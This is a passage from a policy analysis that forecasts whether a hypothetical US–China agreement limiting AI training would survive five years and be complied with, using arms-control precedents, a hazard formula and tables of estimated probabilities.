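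Much of this would happen before anyone signed, and the result would be no agreement. After signing, it would mainly raise the risk that a party leaves for reasons other than a documented violation. When monitoring technology improves, forecasters should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that violations are detected, but shouldn't assume that the agreement will last longer.

### Would a detected run end the agreement at once?

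There are good reasons to expect a quick exit. With only two parties, the injured one could end the agreement over a material breach, and no other members would remain to keep it going. In a fast race, a government may also feel it can't spend six years on diplomacy the way Washington did over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

The timing of the discovery matters a great deal. If monitors discover a training run early, as American satellites discovered the Krasnoyarsk radar, operators can stop it halfway and let inspectors watch the chips. A discovery after the run has finished would look more like the Russian missile, because somebody may have copied the model and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Daley says that a regime that finds the run only then "provides information, not a warning".

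Unlike the nuclear treaties, a declaration rule would also let the injured party restore the balance while remaining in full compliance, by starting and declaring a larger run of its own. The injured party could also use the milder penalties that Daley suggests, such as closer inspection or suspending the violator's market access. These resemble the graduated responses that have kept other disputes from ending a treaty, but they would need to work in days, and the old consultative commissions took months or years.

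If the agreement only requires declarations, a party that discovers a violation seems less likely to leave immediately than the speed of the AI race suggests. Under a cap on training, that party would have to hold back its own training while it waited for the violator to stop, so the pressure to leave would be much greater.

### Notice periods, fixed terms and constraints after exit

The main proposals for exit come from draft agreements that cap training. The draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. A party could leave with 12 months' notice but would remain under constraints afterwards. The draft's enforcement measures suggest that it would first face export controls, diplomatic pressure and sanctions, which could escalate to disruption of its work on superintelligence.

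Finke prefers a fixed term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A party could leave earlier over extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

Finke chose four months so that, if a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips and began building a data centre, the members would be free to respond before it finished. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke wouldn't recommend a withdrawal clause at all.

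A notice period probably does little to delay a government's exit after a violation is found. Under the INF Treaty, both governments suspended their participation on the first day of the notice period. They would be more tempted to do so under an AI agreement. If the United States kept complying for 12 months while China trained in secret, a seven-month US lead could disappear well before the notice expired. A four-month wait might leave the United States three months ahead. The longer period is useful if the accused government has stopped its training run and inspectors can confirm that it has, because the parties then have time to negotiate. If the run is still going, the injured party is likely to suspend its participation.

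Constraints that still apply after a country leaves the agreement would make leaving less rewarding. They could work against a small country that depends on imported chips. They are less likely to work between the United States and China, because each would have to impose them on the other. A government that can't leave openly also has more reason to cheat secretly, so the constraints might lengthen the agreement's formal life while lowering compliance.

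Finke's fixed term would probably weaken the link more. A government that learns of a violation in the fourth year can refuse to renew, which is easier and less provocative than withdrawing. The conditions for relaxing limits also give a party that has come to dislike the agreement something to negotiate over. But companies that expect the limits to lapse can prepare for a burst of training the day after.

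### A five-year forecast

Suppose the United States and China sign a declaration agreement like Daley's, with chip inventories and inspectors, for five years. Survival means that neither withdraws or suspends its participation in that time. Compliance means that neither country carries out a serious undeclared run. Adding false findings to the earlier hazard formula gives

$$h = b + e\,[\,v d + (1-v) f\,]$$

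where $f$ is the chance of a false finding in a year when nobody cheats.

| Input | Favourable | Middle | Adverse | Cases behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit for other reasons, per year ($b$) | 2% | 4% | 8% | The US from the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal; Russia's suspension of New START |
| Serious violation, per year ($v$) | 3% | 8% | 20% | Krasnoyarsk and the Russian cruise missile; Soviet whaling for the upper end |
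| Violation documented within the year ($d$) | 80% | 60% | 50% | Krasnoyarsk, seen by satellite; Iraq before 1991, missed by inspectors |
| False finding, per honest year ($f$) | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | None; the data-centre example above |
| Exit after a finding ($e$) | 15% | 30% | 60% | One in seven IAEA findings; one accuser in three under the ABM, INF and New START treaties |

The middle value of $b$ comes from the same 76 years as the violation rate. Three exits in that time were unrelated to a documented breach of the main limits, which gives a rate of about 4 per cent a year. Four hand-picked agreements are a weak basis for a rate, and the adverse values are partly guesses about how much harder AI would be.

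| Outcome over five years | Favourable | Middle | Adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither party leaves or suspends | 88% | 75% | 43% |
| No serious violation | 86% | 66% | 33% |
| Both | 77% | 53% | 20% |

A forecaster could reasonably put the chance of survival at 43 to 88 per cent and the chance of compliance at 33 to 86 per cent. The ranges are wide because errors in the inputs would tend to be correlated. Hostile governments are more likely to cheat, to accuse others of cheating and to leave.

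In the middle case the yearly risk of exit is about 5.7 per cent. Causes other than a finding ($b$) account for 4 points, exposure of real violations for about 1.4 and false findings for about 0.3. Removing the inspectors would therefore do little for survival. Suppose that only satellites and intelligence remain, that violations rise to 20 per cent a year, and that the chance of documenting one falls to 15 per cent. Ignoring false findings, the agreement then has a 78 per cent chance of lasting five years if nothing else changes, or 70 per cent if unresolved suspicion raises $b$ to 6 per cent. The chance of five years without a serious violation falls from 66 to 33 per cent. This comparison assumes that inspections prevent three violations in five, which nobody has shown for AI.

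The most useful evidence for estimating compliance would come from joint exercises in which one team tries to hide a training run and another tries to find it, with published rates for detection and false alarms. A government that used the incident channel to report an embarrassing failure of its own would also be encouraging. If the exercises showed that monitors usually miss hidden runs, a forecaster should sharply lower the estimate of compliance but might have to slightly raise the estimate of the agreement's survival, because the parties would have fewer findings to quarrel about.

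The wording of the agreement has the most effect on $e$, the chance of exit after a finding. A rapid challenge procedure with agreed penalties short of withdrawal might halve $e$ to 15 per cent, which would raise the middle estimate of survival from 75 to 78 per cent. Replacing declarations with a cap might double $e$ to 60 per cent, which would lower the estimate to 68 per cent. A shrinking American lead would also raise $e$, because each hidden run would matter more.

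Political change could lower the chance of survival more than any of these. Doubling $b$ to 8 per cent would cut it to 60 per cent. The United States left both the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal within a year and a half of a new president taking office, and neither president had negotiated the agreement he left. A five-year agreement signed in 2027 would have to survive the change of president in January 2029.
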